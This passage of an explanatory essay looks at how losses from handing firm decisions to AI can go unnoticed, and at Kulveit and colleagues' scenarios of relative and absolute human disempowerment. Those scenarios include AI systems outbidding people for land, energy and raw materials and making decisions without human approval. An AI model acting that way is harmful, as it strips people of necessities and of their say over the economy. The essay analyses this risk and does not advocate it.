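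Suppose a manufacturer spends $2 billion a year on supplies, spread over 10,000 contracts, and ordinary changes in prices and volumes move the total by about $60 million a year. A new program chooses suppliers that cost 0.5% more than those the firm's purchasing staff would have found, which adds $10 million a year. By the detection formula used for weekly losses, someone who sees only the annual totals would need more than 220 years of data to detect the increase, while the firm can point to the salaries it has saved.

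The manufacturer could find the problem in about a year by leaving a random half of its contracts to the purchasing staff. This assumes that a contract's cost typically differs from its advance estimate by about 10%. A rival would learn nothing unless the manufacturer published the result.

Large investments are even harder to test. A firm may build only one factory in five years, which is too few decisions to randomly assign some to people and others to the model. By the time the results are clear, the firm will have changed its model several times, and executives can blame poor results on demand, interest rates or a competitor. Firms make more hiring decisions, but they can observe the performance of only the people they hired.

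Staff can lose the skills needed for a comparison even before the system arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people to do it. A firm that stopped training buyers three years before it automated purchasing would compare its new program with an already weakened department.

### Prosperity that hides a loss of influence

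Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to the whole economy. They describe "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth and may grow richer through shares, government payments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Growth and technical progress would look healthy by the usual measures, which could hide this loss of influence.

Suppose an economy triples in size while the share of spending that people direct falls from 70% to 35%. If total spending was 100 at the start, people directed 70 of it then and direct 105 now. They can buy 50% more than before, so few will complain, but their influence over what gets made has halved. No firm has suffered a loss that a competitor could learn from, and no single decision caused the change.

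The paper also describes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. That would be easy to notice, but by then people might have lost much of their power to respond. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because sellers need customers, so both would become less effective as AI took over more of the work and the spending.

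Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that such scenarios leave out resistance. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, political movements and differences between countries to push events off a smooth path. People also respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could similarly cause upheaval before AI itself does. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

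If he is right, people may act before any failure is legible. The response to AI agents in the summer of 2026 gives this some support, since it was mostly about future harm. But people who act on fear can also oppose a harmless system because it has a bad reputation and overlook a harmful one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice and coordinate, because companies made rich by AI could use their wealth to shape politics and culture. Jedlička is right that the scenario needs a fuller account of opposition, but his historical comparisons, which he describes as mainly heuristic, can't show that opposition would be strong enough to prevent it.

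Robodebt offers some evidence for both sides. Opposition formed within 17 months and won, though it took another three years to end the averaging. But the scheme sent people demands for money that they could show to a lawyer or a journalist. Someone whose income rises while their influence shrinks would have no such document. To detect the change, people would need regular figures on how many hiring, investment and purchasing decisions AI systems make without human approval, and companies have little reason to publish them.
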